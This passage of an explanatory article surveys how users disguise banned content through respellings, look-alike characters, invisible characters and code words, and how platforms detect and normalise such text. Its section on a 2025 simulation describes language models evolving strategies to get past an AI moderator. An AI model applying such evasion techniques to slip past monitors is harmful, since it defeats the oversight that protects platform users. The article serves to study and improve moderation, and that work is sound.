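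The disguise also caused errors in Twitter's language detector, which classified only 21% of the sample as English, although the annotators found that 92% was. It labelled most of the tweets as Czech, which is not written in Cyrillic letters. A platform that chooses a classifier by language could therefore send such a tweet to the wrong one.

Cooper and colleagues ran the sample through seven hate-speech detectors, first as posted and then with the look-alikes changed back to Latin letters. Average recall rose from 32% to 74%, and recall for the most affected detector rose from 2% to 48%. This is stronger evidence than a test on machine-altered text, because real users wrote the tweets and only the characters differed between the two versions. It is also stronger than a comparison between disguised and ordinary tweets, which might differ in content as well as spelling.

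All seven detectors, however, were openly available research models, not Twitter's own. But the tweets were still online, so Twitter's moderation had missed them or let them stand. The oldest dated from February 2009 and had been online for almost 14 years.

### The spam precedent

Email providers faced the same problem decades earlier, when spammers misspelled words to get past filters that looked for fixed terms. In the early 2000s, many providers and users switched to filters that learned from examples. These filters count how often each string appears in spam and in wanted mail, and use the ratio to estimate how likely a new message is to be spam.

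Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 wanted ones. The word "watches" appears in 100 of the spam messages and 10 of the wanted ones. "W4tches" appears in 20 of the spam messages and in none of the wanted ones. To avoid dividing by zero, the filter adds 0.5 to every count:

- "watches": 100.5 / 10.5 ≈ 10
- "w4tches": 20.5 / 0.5 = 41

The misspelling is now about four times as strong a sign of spam as the correct spelling, because hardly anyone writes it innocently. Spammers who keep using the same misspelling therefore make their messages easier to filter.

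Spammers responded by varying their misspellings, padding messages with harmless text and putting the sales pitch in an image. Providers then relied more on evidence unrelated to spelling, such as the sender's reputation, the links in a message and whether the sending server was authorised to use the address. Spam persists, but providers now divert most of it before anyone reads it, and misspelling alone does little to help a spammer.

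Social media platforms can use some of the same evidence, but their task is harder than filtering spam. People who receive spam don't want it, and they give the filter new examples by marking it, whereas people who read a respelled post often follow its author and don't want to report it. Spammers also send huge numbers of similar messages, while an abusive comment may appear only once.

The biggest difference is that harmless users, such as the sex educators, also respell words, so a respelling is weaker evidence that a post is abusive. Platforms do seem to learn to recognise respellings, though. Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon recognises a respelling and users move on to new codes, images or gestures.

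### What enforcement records leave out

Nobody knows how many evasions succeed, because a successful one leaves little trace in a platform's records. Researchers outside the platforms see mainly what the monitor missed, so they know little about what it caught.

Cooper and colleagues found 90,788 tweets containing homoglyphs, but they could collect only tweets that were still online. Ignoring tweets that users deleted themselves, users had posted about 101,000 tweets matching the search if Twitter had already removed 10% of them, and about 908,000 if it had removed 90%. The count is therefore compatible with both very poor and quite good moderation. The researchers also searched only for certain words in certain disguises, so their total does not show what share of hate speech on Twitter contained homoglyphs.

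The same difficulty affects efforts to track hate speech over time. *Stronger Together* (Wong, 2025) applied a classifier to monthly samples of tweets from New Zealand between June 2018 and May 2023. The share of tweets labelled offensive fell over the period, while an independent research group reported a growing volume of hate speech against LGBTQ+ people. Both findings may be right, since the group looked at several platforms and relied mainly on qualitative evidence.

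The classifier's training data came from a search for known offensive terms, and platforms remove many posts that contain such terms. Wong suspects that the classifier missed hate speech that remained online, which may use other words or spellings. A second version, adapted to New Zealand tweets, also flagged ordinary words such as "staggering" as hate speech because they share strings of letters with slurs. A fall in detected hate speech could therefore mean less hatred, better moderation or more evasion.

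Platforms' transparency reports do not fill this gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms above a certain size to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. But a platform can calculate an error rate from the removals it later reverses, which covers only false positives. If it removes 1,000 posts and restores 40 after appeals, the error rate is 4%, regardless of how many violating posts it missed.

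Meta states that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but this comparison does not include the number of mistakes either makes, so it does not provide an error rate.

A better measure starts from what users see. Meta has for years estimated how common some violations are by having reviewers label a sample of the posts people view. This method can count respelled posts that the software missed, as long as the reviewers understand them. To measure evasion, Meta would also have to record which violating posts contained altered spelling, but its published estimates give only one figure for each type of violation.

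## When does altered spelling become a code language, and can monitoring keep up?

A code language is a shared set of words or meanings that outsiders cannot work out from the written words alone. Respelling can gradually turn into a code language, and a monitor needs different knowledge at each stage. Reviewers who label a sample of posts can usually read a respelled word, but they may not notice when an ordinary word has a private meaning.

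### From a respelled word to a private vocabulary

Suppose a forum bans all mention of cake and its members want to go on discussing it. Their wording might develop like this:

| Stage | What members write | What a monitor needs to recover the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Respelled word | "caek" | Tolerance of spelling errors, or software that corrects them |
| Conventional substitute | "ck" | An entry in a list, or enough examples to learn the short form |
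| Ordinary word with a new meaning | "umbrella" | Examples of the word in use, and a way to tell the new meaning from the old |
| Vocabulary only members know | "The umbrella opens at the harbour", meaning that someone has cake at home | Many of the group's posts, or a member's explanation |

Robustness to spelling noise helps most with "caek", which has the same letters as "cake". It helps less with "ck", which is two edits away from "cake" but also from "cook", "cork" and "cask", so the writer's meaning can't be determined from the spelling alone. It doesn't help at all with "umbrella", which is seven edits from "cake" and contains no spelling error. Training on random misspellings can't teach a model to link the two words, just as it could not link the German "Alarm" with the Swiss German "Wecker".

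Real codes don't always pass through these stages in order. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, a study of Chinese-language reviews on Google Maps, takes its title from a code that combines several steps. The Chinese for "not tasty" is "bu hao chi", which sounds like "bao chi" when spoken quickly. "Bao chi" can mean "newspaper" and "eat", and the code is the English translation of those two words. Both English words are spelled correctly, but a monitor would have to undo the translation and then the pun to recover the complaint.

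The study counts an expression as coded only if the writer disguised its meaning on purpose. Dialect and jargon don't qualify, though they can be just as hard for an outsider to understand. Even the two annotators, both native Chinese speakers, found this distinction difficult, and most of their recurring disagreements were about dialect. One expression that looked like a code turned out to be ordinary Beijing speech.

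Of the 184 distinct coded expressions in the collection, 111 appeared only once, while the most common appeared 102 times. The researchers argue that a code conceals less as it becomes more popular, which is one side of the trade-off that Fillies and colleagues described mathematically.

### What more training data can fix

A natural response to unfamiliar language is to train the monitor on more of it. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, tested how well this works for different kinds of change. They altered English Wikipedia text in nine ways and further trained BERT and its multilingual version on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 altered sentences. The models then had to fill in a hidden word in each of 931 altered test sentences. The table shows how many hidden tokens BERT got right on its first guess for five of the nine changes.

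| Change to the text | No further training (%) | 264 sentences (%) | 2,641 sentences (%) | 26,415 sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar consonants swapped, such as "p" and "b" | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Every letter replaced by the next in the alphabet | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Prefixes and suffixes exchanged for others | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Words replaced by narrower terms | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
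| Words replaced by their opposites | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

With swapped consonants, most of BERT's improvement came from the first 2,641 sentences, and ten times as many added only 3.5 points. Multilingual BERT levelled off even sooner. Its accuracy rose from 2.6% to 10.4% with 264 sentences and reached only 13.2% with a hundred times as many.

For changes of meaning, by contrast, small amounts of training data helped little, but going from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences raised BERT's scores by 10 to 21 points. Multilingual BERT reached 41.7% on text with swapped prefixes and suffixes, almost the 42.0% it had scored on ordinary text before any further training.

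Srivastava and Chiang attribute the difference to the tokeniser, which breaks up respelled words but often leaves a word with a new meaning whole, so the model only has to learn a new use for it. The contrast is imperfect, because accuracy kept rising with more data when the researchers left the spelling unchanged but split every word into single letters.

The test was also harder than moderation, because filling a gap requires the exact tokens, whereas a monitor only has to choose a category. Spelling noise had helped BERT a great deal in sorting Swiss German requests, so such training could still be useful against respelling. But the levelling-off suggests that an operator will soon gain little from collecting more of the same misspellings, and might do better to change how the model processes characters.

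More training data should help a good deal with code words, if the operator can get it. The largest training set contained about 486,000 words, and the researchers altered them by the same rules throughout. A real group may use a code word only a few times before dropping it. Moderators also have to recognise that posts are coded before they can label them as examples.

### What happened after Instagram restricted hashtags

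In 2012, Instagram stopped showing search results for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Twitter imposed no such restrictions, so comparing the two platforms provides a natural experiment. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) studied about 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same data further and added a comparison with Twitter.

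The data covered 17 restricted hashtags and 672 respelled variants that the researchers checked by hand. At least one variant appeared in 51.9% of the Instagram posts but only 15.0% of the tweets. After the restrictions began, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram. On Twitter it changed by 3.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This is fairly good evidence that the restrictions caused much of the respelling, although the Twitter sample was a weak control. It contained only 4,043 tweets and began three months before the restrictions. The researchers also searched Twitter for the variants they had found on Instagram, so they would have missed any that people used only on Twitter.

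The Instagram variants also moved further from the original spellings over time, with strong growth in those three or four edits away. But the most common of these mainly added digits, an underscore or repeated letters to a familiar hashtag. A reader could still recognise them easily, and so could software that strips out such additions, so most of this change was still respelling.

Chancellor told the Daily Dot that users taught each other new variants by putting them next to the original hashtag in the same post. Stewart and colleagues' figures suggest this was uncommon for the 17 restricted hashtags. About 51% of posts contained a variant and no original, which leaves only around 1% with both. Users may have paired new variants with older ones instead, which would teach the meaning just as well.

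People who had been posting under these hashtags for less than ten weeks used more variants, and more extreme ones, than longer-standing members. Individual members tended to return to standard spellings over time, but the overall share of variants kept rising because each wave of newcomers used more of them than the last. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers wanted to prove they belonged or to claim a hashtag as their own. Some may also have been banned users returning with new accounts. The data don't show which of these explanations is correct.

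Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with variants received more likes and comments on average. When Stewart and colleagues accounted for differences between members, posts with more extreme variants still received slightly more likes, but not more comments. Some of the original difference may therefore have come from who was posting rather than from the spelling.

In a Georgia Tech press release, Chancellor proposed keeping the hashtags searchable but showing links to organisations that offer help, and suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. This would give users less reason to alter the spelling, though the study did not test it.

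### From hashtags to images and sound

According to *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018), some users then began to avoid hashtags and other written clues that would link their posts to eating disorder content.

Short videos offer more ways to do this, as Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*. In one illustration, a video combines an everyday image, a slow song about wanting a perfect body, a single harmless word on the screen and a hashtag with an innocent meaning elsewhere. None of these alone would justify removing the video, but people who know the community understand the combination. Blocking the hashtag would also block its innocent uses.

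Correcting for altered spelling can't help with such a video, because nothing in it is misspelled. A monitor would have to interpret the picture, sound and text together, and know what the combination currently means to the group. Shaveet and colleagues give examples but no counts, so their paper doesn't show how much of this content has moved out of text.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

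Researchers usually see a code only after a group has adopted it. In *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to watch evasive language develop from the start by having language models play both the users and the moderator.

Two simulated users exchanged messages while a third model, GPT-4o-mini, enforced a rule with the help of a keyword filter. In one scenario, each user had to convey a four-digit number even though the moderator banned any content about numbers. In the other, a buyer and a seller arranged an illegal pet sale. Each round lasted up to five exchanges and ended early if the moderator detected a violation.

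Between rounds, the users revised two sets of written strategies, one for avoiding detection and one for making themselves understood. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate solutions, favours those that have worked, and creates new ones by combining or changing them. Here a language model did the combining and changing. The researchers ran 15 trials of 50 rounds in each condition.

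The researchers measured how many exchanges the users completed before the moderator stopped them, and how much of the hidden information each user correctly inferred. Both measures generally rose over the 50 rounds, with large fluctuations. The two measures were bound to rise together to some extent because a round that the moderator stopped scored zero for information. The genetic algorithm did better, mainly after round 35, than a simpler method that replaced all the strategies at once.

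The users were still not very good at evasion. GPT-4o did best, completing 136.2 exchanges in the pet scenario and 84.2 in the number game. If these totals cover all 50 rounds, GPT-4o averaged 2.7 and 1.7 exchanges per round, out of a possible five. Alibaba's qwen-turbo averaged about one.

Forty people then rated a sample of GPT-4o's successful conversations on five-point scales for clarity, realism and how well they avoided detection. Most average ratings were 3.4 or higher, though raters found some of the pet conversations forced. The raters were not moderators, and they saw only conversations that had already got past the simulated moderator.

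The simulation shows that language models can find indirect wording by trial and error, but it is weak evidence about how people create codes. The simulated users mostly relied on hints and comparisons, such as a roundabout description of a parrot, and rarely invented code words. Cai and colleagues suspect that training pushes commercial models towards conventional language. Both users in each conversation also ran on the same model, so they probably understood each other's hints more easily than two strangers would.

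The set-up also left out much of what happened on Instagram. It had only two users talking in private, so no newcomers could arrive, no audience could reward a clever phrase with likes, and no code could spread. The moderator did not learn from the messages it missed. A stronger test would start a simulation from conditions on Instagram before the restrictions and check whether it reproduced the respelling that followed.

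### How researchers find coded terms

When an ordinary word takes on a new meaning, its spelling stays the same but the words around it change. A program can therefore search for codes by comparing the words that appear near a term in one community with those that appear near it elsewhere. In 2025, for example, people discussed protests in Los Angeles by calling them a "music festival". The table gives invented counts of how often four words appear near "festival" and "protest".

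| | "tickets" | "band" | "march" | "police" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "festival" in general use | 40 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| "festival" in the group's posts | 20 | 15 | 35 | 30 |
| "protest" in general use | 2 | 3 | 50 | 45 |

Treating each row as a vector, the program can calculate how closely two rows point in the same direction:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The group's "festival" has a similarity of 0.56 to the ordinary "festival" and 0.90 to "protest". This suggests that the word has a second meaning in the group, close to "protest". The method needs many uses of the word, though, and it can't tell whether a particular post is about music or a protest.

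Euphemism detection uses context more directly. A program hides a known sensitive term in each text, and a language model predicts which other words could fill the gap. Words that fit unusually often are candidate euphemisms. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) reports that such a system found euphemisms missing from the researchers' reference list and could work out what a euphemism stood for without labelled examples. But someone has to supply the sensitive terms first, so the approach works best on topics moderators already know.

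Current language models detect coded wording much better than older methods based on word vectors. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, in which two annotators labelled 44.8% as containing coded or disguised wording. Answering "no code" every time would have been right for 55.2% of posts. A method that compared word vectors with those of known coded terms was right for 51.5%, while GPT-5.4 was right for 78.5%.

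Giving GPT-5.4 a description of 11 ways to disguise meaning, from respelling to metaphor, raised its accuracy to 84.3%. It found 62% of the coded expressions, up from 48%, but 71% of its finds were correct, down from 79%. Descriptions that covered fewer kinds of disguise sometimes made the models less accurate than no description, perhaps because the models concentrated on the kinds listed. Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately ignored why people used a code, so their test measures how well a model finds disguised wording, whether or not it is harmful.

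Codes are also much rarer in ordinary text than in these test sets. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* found codes in only 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews, or 0.35%. In the paper's test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92% of coded reviews, and 67% of the reviews it flagged were coded. If the test used all 7,744 reviews in the collection, 900 of them coded, Gemini wrongly flagged about 6% of the uncoded reviews.

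At that rate, among 10,000 ordinary restaurant reviews, it would catch 32 of the 35 coded ones and wrongly flag about 600 others, so only about one flag in 20 would be correct. The true share may be higher, since some of the uncoded reviews were in the collection only because they resembled coded ones.

### Learning a closed group's vocabulary

Dog whistles are expressions that sound harmless to most people but carry a specific message for a target group. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project in which researchers compiled a glossary of about 300 dog whistles and asked a language model for their hidden meanings. Explaining the concept of a dog whistle to the model improved its answers.

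De Kock and colleagues then studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums, one misogynist and one white supremacist, using 19.4 million posts. Software picked out 3,050 candidate words for each forum, based partly on who used them and when. Experts accepted 1,401 as in-group language for the misogynist forum but only 399 for the white supremacist one, so people still had to do a lot of checking after the automatic selection.

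The team then had Meta's Llama 3.3 define accepted terms, and experts judged the definitions. For the misogynist forum, 44.7% were correct when the model received only the term and a short explanation of in-group language, compared with 90.3% when it received fuller instructions and ten posts containing the term. A large model can evidently learn many private meanings from a few examples in its prompt, without the thousands of training sentences that BERT needed.

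The white supremacist forum was harder for the model, which got 73.5% correct when given ten posts. The researchers think this is because that forum uses more acronyms and symbols, whose meaning may not be clear from the surrounding words. Examples can also mislead the model, as with one term that had a hidden meaning but happened to be used literally in all ten posts.

Even a correct definition of a word doesn't show that a post using it breaks a rule. The experts accepted a word if it would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the community. Members also use these words to discuss harmless subjects, so a monitor that flagged every one would be detecting membership rather than rule-breaking.

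### Signals that need no wording

A platform can also look for evidence in an account's behaviour, its connections and other users' reports, without having to decode the message first.

Chancellor told the Daily Dot that many of the active accounts promoting eating disorders on Instagram were short-lived, whereas most users keep their photos up indefinitely. If some of Stewart and colleagues' newcomers were banned users with new accounts, it might be worth reviewing new accounts that immediately use extreme variants. Stewart and colleagues couldn't test whether the newcomers were returning users, because they knew only when an account first used one of the hashtags. Instagram knows when each account was created, so it could check. But genuine newcomers may behave the same way, and a platform that acted on this signal alone would penalise them.

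Moderators can find unfamiliar codes by checking which hashtags appear alongside known ones. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) mapped which hashtags appeared together on TikTok and found seven main clusters. Evasive spellings were linked to hashtags about weight loss but also to mainstream ones about recovery, so moderators would still have to judge the posts themselves.

The risk of false positives is considerable. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared eating disorder discussions on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that people on all three voiced concerns and looked for support in similar ways. It also found that Twitter/X, where moderation was weaker, allowed echo chambers that amplified harmful messages. Flagging everyone connected to the topic would catch people looking for support along with those spreading harmful messages.

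Recommendation systems already use viewers' behaviour to choose videos for them. Shaveet and colleagues cite an estimate that TikTok shows people with eating disorders over 4,000% more videos promoting these disorders than it shows other people. Its system can apparently match these videos to viewers whether or not anyone has decoded their wording. TikTok might be able to use the same viewing patterns to choose videos for human review, although the estimate doesn't show how many harmless videos reviewers would also receive.

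User reports are the oldest of these signals. Shaveet and colleagues recount that early web hosts removed pages promoting eating disorders after complaints from advocacy groups and press coverage. The first social media platforms also relied on complaints, along with keyword searches and human review, but struggled to keep this up as they grew. Reports can supply knowledge that a monitor lacks, but an author's followers may not want to report posts, including respelled ones.

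Shaveet and colleagues therefore propose working with people in recovery who understand the current codes and see this material without wanting to. They would forward videos they come across while using their apps as usual, and clinicians would help judge whether the content promotes harmful behaviour. The team has built a small labelled dataset covering one year of TikTok videos and is developing a continually updated version. The team has not yet measured whether this approach would find new codes before users move on to others.

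## Can the text be cleaned before it is classified?

Operators can normalise text before classifying it, which means converting variant forms, such as respelled words, to one standard form. This doesn't change the classifier, so an engineer who notices a new trick can add a rule instead of collecting examples and retraining. The simplest methods look characters up in a table and make few mistakes, but they can't repair ordinary misspellings. Repairing those requires guessing which word the writer meant, and some guesses are wrong.

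### Standard forms for characters

Unicode can store some characters in more than one way. The "ü" in the Swiss German "hüt" (today) can be a single character, number 252, or a plain "u" followed by a separate pair of dots, number 776. The two look the same on screen, but a blocklist entry stored one way won't match a message stored the other. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four standard forms that remove such differences.

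| Form | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NFD | Splits characters into their parts | "ü" becomes "u" and two dots |
| NFC | Splits them, then joins the parts again | "u" and two dots become "ü" |
| NFKD | Splits them and also replaces stylistic variants with plain characters | A raised 5 becomes an ordinary 5 |
| NFKC | Does the same as NFKD, then joins the parts again | A raised 5 becomes an ordinary 5, and "ü" stays whole |

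NFC and NFD are nearly harmless, because they only merge forms that should look identical. NFKC and NFKD undo more disguises, such as letters in decorative fonts and digits in circles, but they can change the meaning. For example, they turn 2⁵ (32) into 25. The Unicode Consortium warns that these two forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". A platform can limit the damage by giving the normalised copy to the classifier and showing readers the original.

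None of the four Unicode normalization forms changes a text containing only basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so "strow" and "nite" stay as they are. The forms also don't replace a Cyrillic letter with the Latin letter it looks like.

### Comparing look-alikes

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Technical Standard 39, has a separate procedure for look-alikes. The procedure converts each of two strings into a "skeleton" and treats them as confusable if the skeletons match. One of the standard's examples is "paypal" written with the Cyrillic letter that looks like "a".

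Suppose a message contains this name with two Cyrillic letters and an invisible character in the middle. Its codes are 112, 1072, 121, 8204, 112, 1072, 108. For text that runs from left to right, the procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD. Nothing changes here, since the name has no accents.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible. This removes 8204.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group. Both 1072s become 97, the Latin "a".
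4. Convert to NFD again, in case step 3 brought in something that splits.

The result is 112, 97, 121, 112, 97, 108, which is also the skeleton of "paypal" in ordinary letters. An operator can compute the skeleton of every blocklisted term in advance and compare each incoming word's skeleton with them.

The skeleton is meant for comparing names, such as usernames and web addresses, and is a poor replacement for the text itself. For example, the digit 1 and the small letter "l" are in the same group, so the skeleton of "11 May" begins with two letters. The groups are also broad. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three go in the same group, even if nobody would confuse the first with the third. The Unicode Consortium tolerates a test that is sometimes too inclusive because a finer measure of similarity would need much more computation and better data.

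Operators who combine this table with NFKC also have to choose which to apply first, because the order changes the result for characters on which the two conflict. The developer paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, counts 31 such characters among the table's roughly 6,565 entries.

A simpler check looks for words that mix alphabets. It lists the scripts each character can belong to and flags the word if its characters have no script in common. The altered "paypal" fails this check because "p" is only Latin and character 1072 is only Cyrillic. Japanese passes, although it combines several scripts, because the standard counts them as one writing system. But a word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes also passes, such as the standard's example, "scope".

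Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would catch "scope", but it would also put Latin letters into ordinary Russian words and break them into odd tokens. Replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, or in messages that are otherwise in English, is safer. In the tweets that Cooper and colleagues collected, changing the look-alikes back to Latin letters more than doubled the average recall of seven detectors.

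### Invisible characters

Deleting every invisible character is easy and usually does no harm to English text, but some other scripts need these characters to show words correctly. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner between two of its letters and "names of" without it. Malayalam needs the same character in its word for "eyewitness", and Sinhala needs a related one to write "Sri Lanka" properly. Emoji also use invisible characters, such as the joiner that links a woman and a rocket to make the female astronaut. If a program deletes the joiner, the reader sees two separate emoji.

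The skeleton procedure deletes these characters, so it can't tell the two Persian words apart. For names, the standard describes the contexts in which a joiner normally changes how the neighbouring letters look. A cleaning program could use the same contexts to keep joiners in Persian and delete them between Latin letters, where they do nothing.

### What simple rules achieve

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, combined several such rules in one program at Meta. It removes invisible characters and most punctuation inserted inside words, and converts look-alikes. It also restores words that writers have partly masked with symbols, by matching the length and the first and last letters against a list. (On a forum that bans the word "cake", a rule like this would also read "c**e" as "cake" when the writer meant "code".)

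They tested the program with five hate-speech classifiers on 4,120 English examples. The table shows the classifiers' average scores, calculated from the paper's individual results. On unaltered text, the average was 74.1 without cleaning and 74.2 with it, so the rules did not lower it.

| Alteration | Score without cleaning | Score with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
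| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Spaces inside words | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typing errors | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The rules undid the first three kinds of alteration almost completely but had no effect on typing errors. The program handled about 77 texts a second, or roughly 6.7 million a day, on an ordinary server processor without the graphics chips that large models need.

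Deliberate attackers were harder to stop. Meta's security specialists wrote 98 altered messages, some of them after reading the program's code, and cleaning raised the average score on these only from 39.5 to 41.3. That is a very small gain, though Bitton and colleagues describe the program's gains against such attackers as sufficient. Many of the messages used typing errors or symbols in place of letters, which the rules didn't cover.

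### Facebook's rules and word vectors

Bhalerao and colleagues, who studied engagement bait on Facebook, used two simple rules and a new kind of word vector. One rule removes a character that alternates with the letters of a word, like the hyphens in "l-i-k-e". It also targets the invisible non-joiner that Persian needs, but it acts only on repeated separators, so it should not change a Persian word that contains just one. The other rule converts look-alikes, including pairs of symbols that together resemble a letter. It also strips accents, which would turn the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already).

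The word vectors were for misspellings that the rules can't undo. To keep the vectors of a word and its misspellings close together, Bhalerao and colleagues described each word by its similarity to about 385 reference words. For two different words,

similarity = length of the shorter word / edit distance

and for identical words it is twice the length. Suppose that the only reference words are "like" and "share". "Like" then gets the numbers 8 and 1, and "likee" gets 4 and 1.25. These two vectors point in almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is identical). A small neural network then adjusts the vectors according to the words that appear nearby, so that they reflect meaning as well as spelling.

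The vectors became less sensitive to misspelling, but they also blurred real differences. The researchers expect "probable" and "provable", for example, to get the same spelling description. In the final test, FastText, an older kind of vector built from short strings of letters, did better once the same two rules had cleaned the text. Its AUC on altered posts was 0.751, compared with 0.673 for the new vectors. Without the rules, FastText scored 0.635 on altered posts and 0.790 on ordinary ones, so the rules recovered about three quarters of the loss. The test favoured the rules, because the researchers had written them to undo five of the ten kinds of alteration they made to the posts.

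### Spell correction

A basic spell corrector finds words missing from its dictionary, lists the dictionary words within one or two edits, and picks the most common. Better ones also consider the rest of the sentence. Spell correction can repair "strow", which character tables leave unchanged, but there are often many candidates. Bhalerao and colleagues found about 25 English dictionary entries within one edit of "like".

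The *NoisyHate* preprint tested four spelling correctors on respellings that people had actually written. Overall accuracy was 0.755 for Google's corrector, 0.728 for the free program pyspellchecker, 0.633 for Microsoft Bing's and 0.583 for NeuSpell, a toolkit of neural networks. Even the best corrector failed on about a quarter of the cases, and accuracy varied greatly by type of alteration. Pyspellchecker is simple but nearly matched Google's corrector and beat NeuSpell, so more sophisticated tools aren't necessarily better at undoing deliberate respellings. These tools date from the early 2020s, and current ones may do better.

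The comparison doesn't measure how often a corrector changes a word that was already right. Dialect words are especially at risk. In the Swiss German question "Isches hüt sunnig?", a standard German corrector would probably change "sunnig" to "sonnig", which helps. But "hüt" (today) is only one edit from "Hut" (hat) and three from the standard German "heute", so the corrector might well change it to "Hut". Surnames and place names are also at risk, because they are often missing from dictionaries and can be one letter away from a common word.

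### Recognising words in context

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a neural network to correct misspellings. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. The network uses the whole sentence to predict the intended word at each position.

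They tested the recogniser with a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. An attacking program tried single-letter changes inside words until the classification changed, which cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The recogniser raised accuracy to between 68% and 75%, depending on how it handled words outside its 10,000-word vocabulary.

| Treatment of unknown words | Words recognised wrongly (%) | Sensitivity (%) | BERT's accuracy under attack (%) |
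|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the word as written | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 |
| Use the guess of a recogniser with a larger vocabulary | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 |
| Replace the word with "a" | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 |

The most accurate recogniser did not protect BERT best. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, which they define as the number of different recogniser outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. An attacker who tries 100 misspellings of a word has 30 chances to mislead the classifier if the recogniser turns them into 30 different outputs, but only 11 if it turns them into 11.

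Replacing unknown words with "a" gives an attacker the fewest options, but it discards information. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser changed names that were spelled correctly. The effect could be worse for moderation, because if the recogniser failed to recognise an insult, it would replace the word that made the message abusive.

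### Rewriting by a language model

Operators can now have a large language model rewrite each message in plain spelling before they classify it. In principle this handles phonetic spellings, abbreviations and even some slang, none of which a character table can undo.

A model asked to restore damaged text may make other changes or refuse. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of its restoration instructions led the model to change words that were fine, or to refuse text it judged inappropriate. The instructions had to tell the model explicitly to recover the text and not to judge it. Refusals are a particular problem in moderation because inappropriate messages are the ones a classifier needs to detect. Removing toxicity during restoration would also cause problems. The Korean test set in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying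 Korean Toxicity* includes a task in which a model restores a toxic message and detoxifies it at the same time, which might suit a reader but would hide the violation from a classifier. Another task, restoring altered but harmless sentences, is a useful check on whether a cleaner preserves innocent meanings.

The most complete recent measurements come from *ReCAST* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese text messages by researchers at the telecoms company China Unicom. The study used 1,000 real messages. About a quarter were harmless, and the rest promoted fraud, gambling or pornography, often in disguised wording. All four methods in the table use the same 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Recall here is the share of risky messages that the model put in any of the three risky categories.

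| Method | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | False positives (%) | Average delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the message as written | 75.8 | 79.2 | 6.8 | 0.67 |
| The same, with 20,000 more altered training examples | 80.6 | 85.1 | 6.4 | 0.68 |
| Restore the message, then classify it | 83.4 | 86.2 | 2.8 | 1.42 |
| Learn restoration in training, then classify directly | 86.6 | 89.5 | 2.8 | 0.71 |

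Restoring the text first raised recall by 7 points and more than halved false positives. It also doubled the delay, because one model had to write out each message before another could classify it.

The last method avoids most of that delay because the model doesn't write out the restored message when in use. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, helped to prepare training examples that mark each disguised phrase and give its plain form. The smaller model first learned to produce these annotations along with the category, and then to produce only the category. It did better than the two-step method. One likely reason is that the two-step method passes any restoration mistakes to the classifier, whereas this model still has the original text.

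The false-positive figures are uncertain because they come from only 250 harmless messages, so 2.8% is 7 messages and 6.8% is 17. Huang and colleagues state that none of these messages contained deliberate disguises, although some had typing errors or unusual characters, so the test doesn't measure how the method would treat people who respell words for harmless reasons, like the sex educators on TikTok. Most of the remaining false positives were genuine notices from banks and other financial firms, which customers may urgently need. The company had not yet tried the method on live traffic.

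### Reading the message as a picture

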